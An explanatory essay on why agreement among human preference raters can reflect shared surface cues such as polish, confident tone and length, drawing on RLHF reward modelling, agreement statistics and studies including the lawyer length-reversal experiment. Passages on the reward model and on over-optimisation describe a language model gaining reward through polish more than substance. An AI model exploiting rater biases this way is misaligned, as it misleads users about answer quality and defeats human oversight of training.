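# Why agreement between human raters can be fragile: shared surface cues in preference labelling

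## How preference labels are made and what agreement between raters shows

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers. They use them to train models towards answers that people like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use them to compare finished models, as on public leaderboards where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The people who give the labels are called raters, or annotators in many papers.

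Most prompts have no answer key that shows, for example, which of two draft emails is better. Teams therefore often check the quality of their labels by giving the same pair of responses to several raters and counting how often they choose the same one. They then treat high agreement as a sign that the labels are good.

But raters can agree for bad reasons. Every response has surface cues, which a reader can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting, fluency or a confident tone. It also has substance, which a reader does have to check, such as whether the answer is correct, complete and suited to the request. Raters who all rely on the same cue will agree with each other whether or not the cue has anything to do with substance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful among the common sources of error in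 preference data.

### From two responses to a trained model

Making a preference label starts with a prompt, such as a question about a tax form. A language model writes two responses, a rater reads both and picks one, and the project stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses. Sometimes raters also give a rationale, their stated reason for the choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), for example, raters ticked one of five options: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other.

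Developers then train a reward model on the labels. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number. The usual recipe borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula assumes each response has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), this means minimising the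 average of −log P over all the labelled pairs. That expression doesn't include the rater's reason, so a label that came from ten minutes of checking has the same weight as one that came from a glance at the bullet points.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, which is often the model they started from, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes. They do this because the reward model only approximates human judgement. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, warns that a system optimised too hard against a reward model can score well with that model and poorly with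 humans. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but the language model still learns whatever patterns the labels contain.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say this pipeline assumes that a rater has a preference about the two responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal where raters disagree. They think the field has worked mostly on pooling and much less on whether the labels measure anything. Counting agreement doesn't settle that question, and knowing what the usual statistics compute helps explain why.

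### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree that 20 are statements and 50 are requests, so raw agreement is 70%.

Some of that would happen even if both were guessing. One of the two uses "statement" for 30% of the items and the other for 40%, so two people guessing at those rates would match on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. Cohen's kappa takes this out:

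kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the utterances, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing at those rates.

When one label is rare, kappa can be low even if raters agree on most items. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on features of news articles that trigger cognitive biases, two annotators marked 50 articles for appeals to what everyone else is doing. One found the feature in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50. But two people who rarely say yes will agree on most articles by chance (87% in this case), so kappa was only 0.23. The counts imply that both annotators found the feature in only one article.

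Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement from how likely raters are to label at random and happen to match, which keeps it close to the raw percentage when one label is rare. On the *BAIT* counts it is about 0.89. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same ratings. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which statistic produced it. Preference labels mostly avoid this discrepancy. If the interface shuffles which response appears on the left, each side wins about half the time, and Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that kappa and AC1 are equal when prevalence is 50%.

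When raters give scores instead of choices, researchers use other measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever its slope, so even a perfect correlation need not mean that the scores match, as *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* points out. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or error. One version of the ICC ignores constant differences between raters, such as one rater always scoring a point higher, while another counts them as disagreement. According to Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, a clear gap between the two versions is evidence of such systematic differences.

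The choice of agreement statistic can greatly affect the result, as Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) showed in *Two Emojis of Difference* when they audited their own benchmark. Eight language models summarised the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary of 290 sentences on a five-point scale. The Pearson correlations between raters were 0.17 to 0.18, which the two researchers had at first reported as low but positive agreement. But the raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and Pearson correlation ignores such differences. When they were counted as disagreement, the ICC for a single rater was 0.12, and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient that can handle ordered scales, was 0.014, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

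### Reliability and validity

All of these numbers concern reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or when another rater makes it. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because if raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data. But agreement doesn't establish validity, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Bridging the Gap* makes the same point about human feedback on generated text and adds that, even without a shared prejudice, vague instructions can lead a whole group of raters to judge something slightly different from what was intended.

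Precise instructions can also lead raters to agree on labels that miss what they are meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and got their coders to agree. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime drama with a lot of fighting. The coders had presumably all applied the same rules to the same visible events, but the rules didn't match what viewers mean by violence. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines inter-rater reliability as the extent to which independent raters agree *given the instructions they share*, and the television case shows how much agreement can depend on those instructions.

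To check validity, a project needs evidence from outside the panel. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on bias in automated judges (language models that do a rater's job), describes a fairly careful check. Three trained raters scored each response, and the team planted deliberately damaged responses to catch raters who weren't paying attention. The team compared the ratings with a more expert team's labels for 210 randomly chosen items, then computed agreement. All three raters gave the same answer 81% of the time. Of these checks, the comparison with experts is the one that tests validity. It depends on the experts' judgment, and they might be following cues of their own, but it can show a problem with the ratings even when agreement is high.

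### A worked example

An invented case shows how much agreement between raters can differ from their accuracy. Suppose one response in each pair is better in substance and one is more polished. Each rater simply picks the more polished response 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, the rater judges substance, and 70% of those judgements are correct. Assume for now that polish is unrelated to substance, so the more polished response is the better one in half the pairs.

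When the more polished response is also the better one, a rater picks it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. When it is the worse one, the rater picks the better response only by judging on substance and doing so correctly, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The average is 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Two such raters who choose independently agree when both are right or both are wrong. They agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 89% of the pairs where polish and substance coincide, and on 0.14² + 0.86² = 76% of the pairs where the two conflict. Overall, they agree on 82% of pairs. Because the responses are in shuffled order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.65, which many project teams would consider a good result.

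Two raters who ignore polish and judge only substance, with the same 70% success rate, agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.16. A project manager who saw only these statistics would reject this panel, even though it is the better one.

Majority voting widens the gap between the two kinds of rater. The majority of five substance raters is right on 84% of pairs, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel, but the majority of five polish-led raters is right on 51%. The polish-led raters all make the same mistake, so it doesn't cancel, and adding more of them makes the vote a more accurate measure of which response is more polished.

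| Panel | Two raters agree | Kappa | One rater is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance only | 58% | 0.16 | 70% | 84% |
| Polish-led, polish unrelated to quality | 82% | 0.65 | 54% | 51% |
| Polish-led, polish on the better response in 90% of pairs | 87% | 0.75 | 86% | 90% |
| Polish-led, polish on the worse response in 90% of pairs | 77% | 0.54 | 22% | 12% |

In the lower rows, the polish-led raters behave as before, and only how often the more polished response is the better one changes. When it is better in 90% of pairs, as it might be if careful writers tend to be careful about facts, each rater is right 86% of the time. That falls to 22% when the more polished response is worse in 90% of pairs. Accuracy differs by 64 percentage points between the two cases but agreement differs by only ten, so it is nearly impossible to tell from agreement alone whether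 the raters' shared cue is a good guide or a terrible one.

This also means that following a surface cue isn't always a mistake. In the 90% world, the polish-led rater beats the rater who carefully judges substance and is right 70% of the time. The problem comes from training a reward model on these labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model able to detect both features would give about 2.3 points for being the polished response and about 0.5 for being the better one. It would learn the same weights in all the polish-led worlds, because raters judge any given pair the same way in each. A language model in training can then gain nearly five times as much reward by adding polish as by improving the answer, even if the labels were mostly right.

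The example assumes that the substance raters err independently. Real raters often get the same hard questions wrong, so a majority vote of five would improve accuracy by less than the example's rise from 70% to 84%. The example also assumes that one response in each pair is better. Kraus and Kroll argue that when a task draws on raters' own beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist or political language, disagreement can be information worth keeping. In such tasks, a kappa of 0.16 might not be a defect.

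### Robust and fragile agreement

The panels in the example differ in how their agreement would respond to a change. Agreement is robust if it persists when someone changes the surface cues or when raters examine the substance more closely, and fragile if it disappears or reverses. These are working definitions, since the research on preference labelling has no settled terms for the distinction. Robustness is a matter of degree and depends on the particular change. For example, agreement might persist when someone removes all the bullet points but disappear when they also remove the confident tone.

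Agreement between raters is usually stronger evidence when they have different reasons for it. Suppose two raters compare two programs. One runs both and sees the first crash. The other runs neither but notices that the first calls a function that doesn't exist. Both prefer the second program, and their agreement is strong evidence that it is better, because it would take two separate errors for both raters to be wrong. If both had preferred it because it "looks cleaner", the second rater's judgment would have added very little to the first's.

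When two of the invented substance raters with independent errors agree, they are right 84% of the time. When two polish-led raters agree, and polish is unrelated to quality, they are right 55% of the time. Now suppose two raters judge substance using the same check, which works 70% of the time, so they are always right or wrong together. They agree on every pair, but their shared verdict is right 70% of the time, no better than either rater alone. Their agreement is therefore worthless as confirmation, even though the check is sound.

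Agreement isn't necessarily more trustworthy when raters have different reasons for it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If these raters pick the same response, their labels match even though each rater answered a different question. Their reasons would count as independent support for the label only if all three were answering the same question.

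### Three kinds of test

Researchers have roughly three ways to find out which kind of agreement their raters show. They can change the cue, ask the same rater again, or compare raters' reasons.

Changing the cue is the most direct test. An experimenter keeps the content fixed, moves the polish from one response to the other, and checks whether the rater's choice follows the content or the polish. Suppose the invented raters judge each pair afresh each time. If the pair is unchanged the second time, a polish-led rater chooses the same content both times in 82% of cases. If the polish switches sides, this drops to 18%. For a substance rater, it is 58% either way. Changing only the cue is difficult, since a shorter answer usually leaves something out. A test that varies length also can't reveal a shared bias toward a confident tone.

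When researchers can't rewrite the responses, they can look for pairs in which the cue is already equal. Sadab and Sakhawat did this with their emoji ratings. A system's average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the variation in average rating between systems. When they compared only outputs in which two systems had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence (2,599 comparisons), Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.12, so the old order mostly disappeared, and the abstract's description of this as a reversal of the leaderboard is a little strong. An extra emoji may also carry some real information about the emotion, in which case matching on the count removes some of that information along with the cue.

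The emoji study also shows that disagreement between raters doesn't rule out the influence of a surface cue. Its three raters hardly agreed. One gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, another gave less than a tenth of a point more, and the third showed no clear effect. The average of their scores still followed length closely enough to decide the ranking.

Asking the same rater again can mean repeating the item later, rewording it, or swapping the order of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend all of these, along with comparing a rater's answers across different items that involve the same value, and they find considerable instability in two existing datasets. A rater who reverses a choice when the responses trade places didn't have a very firm preference for either one. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, though. In the invented case, the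 polish-led raters repeat their choices 82% of the time and the substance raters 58%, so a plain repeat test would wrongly favour the polish-led raters. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret the criterion differently from one another but apply their own interpretations consistently.

Researchers can ask raters to explain their choices, by writing free text, ticking categories or marking words, and then check whether raters who agree on a label also agree on the reasons for it. However, the reason a rater gives may not be what determined the choice. Someone swayed by a confident tone can sincerely tick "more accurate".

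However, researchers can infer a rater's rule without asking for it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) sets out a formal test for people judging whether a text is faithful. Under the strict rule, a text passes only if every part of it does. An automated judge scores each part, and the test uses these scores to compute both the strict verdict and a simple average. Raters who apply the strict rule should track the strict verdict more closely than they track the average score. If their ratings track the average at least as closely, they are probably using a laxer rule, such as passing any text in which enough of the parts hold up. The proof requires the automated judge's error rate to stay below a certain bound, so this check on the raters also depends on a trustworthy measure of substance from outside the panel.

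## Confident wording and the errors raters miss

A confident tone is one of the few surface cues that researchers have tested against an outside check of the facts. In an early controlled test, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first measured how much factual errors count in raters' overall scores. They then varied how confident the responses sounded and looked at which errors raters caught. Their models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are now very old, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about raters' behaviour are more lasting, and later experiments have retested parts of them.

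### What an overall score leaves out

Four language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Including human-written reference texts, there were 900 outputs. One group of crowd workers marked each output for ten types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual errors and inconsistency (misstating something from the request). Another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important.

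Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. This method estimates how much the score drops when each error is present and gives zero weight to errors that add little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

The four error types with no weight were also the rarest. Lasso tends to shrink the weights of rare errors most, so their zero weights don't show that raters ignore them. Rarity can't explain the low weight of factual errors, though, because the crowd marked them in about 6% of outputs and refusals in only about 2%.

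Raters may have noticed the factual errors and not minded them much, or they may not have noticed them. The regression can't separate these explanations because one group marked the errors and another scored quality. The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, and in almost every category these followed the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did. This suggests that noticing errors matters, but a rater who dislikes a response might both score it low and mark more errors, which would produce the same pattern.

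The panel was good by the usual standards. Five people rated each of 200 pairs, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. The researchers also planted responses that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored these below the other response in the pair over 97% of the time.

That check catches raters who don't read the responses, but not those who read without verifying claims, because a description of the wrong product is easy to spot. Raters also marked the planted responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although moving a text to another prompt adds neither and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a first impression of the whole response and let it influence every box they ticked.

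### Changing the tone

For the tone experiment, the researchers used four hidden instructions in the prompts, which told the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to answer authoritatively and persuasively, to use very simple language, or to use very complex language. They collected 1,500 outputs, including some from prompts with no added instruction. Crowd workers marked the errors as before. To estimate the true rates, the three researchers also marked 300 examples for each error type. The table gives the share of responses that each group marked, excluding refusals.

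| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd marked far fewer errors than the researchers in every row, and the gap was largest for assertive text. By the crowd's marks, the assertive responses were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. Someone choosing between these systems on the crowd's factuality marks would therefore have picked the least accurate one.

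Complex language had less effect on factuality judgements. The crowd's marks hardly differed between simple and complex text, and the researchers found somewhat fewer factual errors in the complex text. But both an assertive tone and complex language seemed to hide repetition. The crowd found repetition in 1.2% of assertive responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For complex responses, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. Raters can spot repetition without looking anything up, so skipped fact-checking doesn't explain all the errors they missed.

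### Why agreement and voting don't catch the errors

The instructions asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues paid 60p per pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read a prompt and two responses and check both for every type of error. A rater who doesn't look up a claim leaves the box empty, which counts as "no error", so skipped checks lower the error count. A confident tone would lower it further if it made claims seem less in need of checking.

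Raters can agree closely while missing most factual errors. Suppose a fifth of responses contain a factual error, and each rater independently misses 80% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. Two such raters still give the same mark to 94% of responses, mostly because neither marks an error, and their AC1 is 0.93.

A majority vote makes this worse. One of these raters catches 20% of the errors, but a majority of five catches only 6%, because most of the panel misses any given error. Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four marks and split ties, a rule that would catch about 10% with the same invented raters.

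Their agreement figures suggest that voting discarded many marks. Rare labels don't pull AC1 down, so it can fall to 0.64 only if individual raters ticked the factual-error box fairly often. If they agreed at least as often as chance predicts, they must have ticked it for about 16% of responses or more. After voting, the rates were between 4% and 8% for the four models and the reference texts. So some of the gap between the crowd and the researchers may come from the vote, and individual raters may have noticed more errors than the table shows.

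Some of the discarded marks would have been wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 error marks that crowd workers had made in generated text and judged only 45.3% of them correct, although the workers had passed a qualifying task. Missed errors are also common in other datasets. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people reviewed possible errors that a language model had flagged in summaries. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled factually consistent.

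Pooling can help under a different rule, where a response goes to someone who checks it properly if even one rater marks an error. Five of the invented raters would then catch 67% of the errors together. This rule requires extra checking, and with real raters much of that would be spent on false alarms. Hosking and colleagues also think that careful aggregation could reduce the problem.

Averaging overall scores fails for the same reason that voting failed with the raters who were swayed by polish. If every rater adds half a point for a confident tone, the average of a hundred raters still includes that half point.

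### How far the design supports the conclusion

The estimate of the true error rates depends on three people who knew the hypothesis and could recognise an assertive response by reading it. They acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. The sample was also small. Judging by the percentages, they marked about 60 outputs per instruction (48 for the cautious one, after removing refusals), so the 24.6% for assertive text is 14 responses out of 57. The crowd's shortfall grew from 16 percentage points with no added instruction to 22 with the assertive one, an increase that could easily be chance. The difference between cautious text (a shortfall of 5 points) and assertive text is stronger evidence, at roughly twice its standard error.

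A bigger problem is that the hidden instructions changed what the responses said as well as how they sounded. The refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, and removing the refusals leaves only the questions that the model still answered under that instruction. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin, while the assertive version gave a recipe for sloe gin. A rater would have had good reason to prefer the assertive answer regardless of its tone.

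The same problem affects the link between tone and overall quality. Quality scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity, but Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to determine which causes which. Their rating form adds to the difficulty because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually persuasive.

Later evidence suggests that readers' sense of how confident an answer is partly follows its correctness. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) perceived genuine answers as more confident than made-up ones. The correlation of 0.68 is therefore weak evidence that a confident tone raises quality scores. The error marks are better evidence of a bias, because the crowd and the researchers judged the same kind of error and reached opposite rankings.

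### Later tests of tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing only the tone. Each of 800 crowd workers saw a moral scenario with an image, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it and the model's verdict. The researchers planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some of the reasoning and left the rest clean. Separately, they swapped individual words to make the text hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

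So the effect remains when the content stays fixed, but it is much smaller than in the 2023 experiment. Part of it may also come from a change in how willing people were to say "error". The three tone rates average about 46%, while workers caught an average of 58% of the planted errors across the three types, so the tone rates appear to include the error-free explanations. In that case, some of the drop under a confident tone could be fewer false alarms.

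Tone barely changed how much workers agreed with the verdict or how far they trusted the system. A preference label is closer to these overall judgements than to an error check. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that confident wording hides errors than that it makes raters prefer a response. However, each worker saw only one explanation, and tone may matter more when a rater sees a confident response next to a hedged one.

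Whether workers caught an error depended more on the kind of error than on the tone. They caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details but only 39% of the omissions. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raters of newer models may therefore miss many errors even when the tone is neutral.

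How far raters should trust a confident tone depends on how well a model's tone tracks its accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed people a hard geography question and only the opening words of an answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, and the rate across languages ranged from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. On a separate set of exam questions in English, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 38%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the Llama models weren't, so a rater would learn a little from GPT-4o's confident tone and almost nothing from theirs.

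Hedges can help people spot a model's errors if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI partner's moves in a puzzle, with 42 participants in each condition. Hedged messages made the moves seem less correct. When the researchers used the true answers to put hedges on the wrong moves, participants became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. Participants didn't improve in the same way when the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, because that uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the model's internal confidence seems to have been a better guide. Adjusting explanations to match that confidence helped users distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

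Even attentive raters can keep missing errors if they have no way to learn that they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the accurate assistant and 48% for the inaccurate one, and the researchers describe the two as equally persuasive. Students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right with two options to choose from, so careful reading would often not have been enough. Raters who compare open-ended responses mostly don't get such feedback.

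In *When Should I Trust This?*, an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) also found that feedback outweighed confidence signals. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or more confident language. These signals had small effects on how people perceived the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

Paying raters for accuracy may not replace feedback. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with incentives to do well. But The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9%, and monetary incentives barely helped.

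A confident tone doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI judged whether someone was being deceptive. In the version with a less accurate AI, participants' own ratings differed from an indecisive "deceptive" verdict by 6 points on average and from a very confident one by 40. Part of that increase may be because a confident verdict is nearer the end of the scale, which leaves more room to differ. But the gap for very confident "truthful" verdicts was only 23 points, so participants seem to have been especially reluctant to accept confident accusations.

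There is less evidence about expert raters. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts tested question-answering systems for scholarly work. Most preferred a system that admitted its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer, whereas the crowd raters in the 2023 experiment gave cautious responses the lowest quality scores. Only one of the ten experts checked the citations without first coming across a problem. Experts may therefore be less attracted to confident wording but still miss errors they could have found.

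Partial training doesn't seem to be enough protection either. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and their confidence didn't reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Neither study tested specialists and crowd workers on the same errors in both confident and hedged wording, so neither shows whether expertise weakens the effect of tone.

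## Length and formatting in expert comparisons and public votes

Longer answers usually contain more information, so it can be hard to tell whether raters are rewarding length or content. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They had lawyers compare pairs of legal documents twice, and reversed which document was longer the second time. Arena, a public chatbot ranking, leaves answers unchanged and adjusts statistically for length and formatting after people vote.

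### Lawyers comparing legal documents

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to compare two ways for lawyers to judge the quality of documents. A lawyer can score one document against a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points, or read two documents and pick the better one. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They used 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief or listing the steps needed to close a share purchase.

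Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. The researchers prompted it for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. The levels therefore reflect the quality requested, which may differ from what the model produced. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. An automated judge, GPT-5.4, also preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels about two-thirds of the time.

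In the pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With the rubrics, the higher-level document got the better score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, versus 4.7 minutes for each rubric score.

Pooling the judgements makes the gap between the methods look much larger. For each task, the researchers combined the lawyers' choices into a ranking of the three quality levels. These rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the average rubric scores. However, in all 30 tasks average document length followed the same order, with the excellent documents longest and the intermediate ones shortest. The lawyers' pooled rankings therefore matched length exactly as well as they matched intended quality.

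Always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, so individual lawyers weren't simply following that rule. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the documents. That is about the rate expected if lawyers chose independently and each had a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level. The lawyers shared a modest lean towards the higher level, some of which could have come from length.

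The original comparisons can't show how much length affected the choices, because the higher-level document was nearly always longer. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level document 56% of the time, while those with four to seven years chose it 74% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been either worse at recognising the intended quality or less impressed by length.

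### Reversing which document is longer

For the follow-up, 12 of the lawyers returned to judge revised versions of 300 pairs they had judged before. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same. Claude wrote a new version of the intermediate document, still at the lower quality setting, with a target length that differed from the excellent document's by the same amount as before but in the opposite direction. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the original intermediate one had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000.

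| Comparison | Pairs | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent or good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers' preference for the excellent documents disappeared, and they may have slightly preferred the longer, supposedly worse ones. The 26.7-percentage-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41, which is wide partly because few lawyers took part.

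Suppose for now that the new versions differed from the old ones only in length. Lawyers who ignored length would then have chosen the excellent document about 70% of the time again, and lawyers who judged only by length would have chosen it about 30% of the time. The lawyers actually chose it 43.7% of the time, which is about two-thirds of the way from 70% to 30%. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate that about 66% of the original preference for excellent documents, measured above the 50% expected by chance, is associated with length.

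The lawyers' shared preference was fragile, as the term is used here. If they choose independently, with the same probabilities for every pair within a set, two of them would agree on about 58% of the original pairs but only 51% of the reversed ones.

### What the 66% estimate depends on

The estimate comes from a simple model, in which L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else:

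- original lengths: share choosing excellent = 50% + Q + L
- reversed lengths: share choosing excellent = 50% + Q − L

Solving these equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so L makes up 66% of the total. The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the effects of all other differences between the documents stay the same.

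The experiment can't test these assumptions, because it has only two results and the model needs both of them to find L and Q. But the same two results show how far the estimate would move if the assumptions were wrong:

| Assumption | Share of the preference associated with length |
|---|---|
| The paper's model | 66% |
| Being shorter hurts twice as much as being longer helps | 44% |
| Being longer helps twice as much as being shorter hurts | 88% |
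| The new version has better content, worth 10 points to it | 41% |
| The new version has worse content, costing it 10 points | 90% |
| Effects add up on the Bradley-Terry scale instead of in percentage points | 65% |

The estimate depends little on the choice of scale but heavily on the other assumptions. The biggest concern is probably that the new versions had different content. The excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, so a new intermediate version would be about three times as long as the old one. Completeness was one of the six dimensions of quality, and a document three times as long can cover much more. If the extra text contained useful analysis, some of the lawyers who switched were right to do so. In the extreme case, the new versions were better than the excellent documents and length itself had no effect. If the extra text was padding, the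 effect of length would be larger than 66%.

Even if the model is correct, the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues do not call the result a measure of length bias, since good legal work often needs space for exceptions and difficult cases. In a fuller experiment, researchers could produce both documents in each pair at two lengths. Comparisons at equal length would show the effect of everything other than length without assuming symmetry, and experts could check whether the longer versions had better content.

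The result also weakens the case for pairwise comparison over rubrics. The model implies that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if length were balanced, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. However, these figures cover different sets of pairs, and the researchers reversed the lengths only for pairwise comparisons. The rubric scores might also have changed if the lengths had been reversed there.

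### Adjusting a public ranking for style

Arena's visitors write their own prompts and vote on the answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control when the ranking was still known as LMSYS Chatbot Arena. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one strength score for each language model. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

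P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(left) − s(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here, s is a model's strength. The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, and each γ is the weight on one difference. The regression estimates the weights and strengths together from the votes. A model's adjusted strength is meant to show how well the model would do if its answers matched its rival's in length and formatting.

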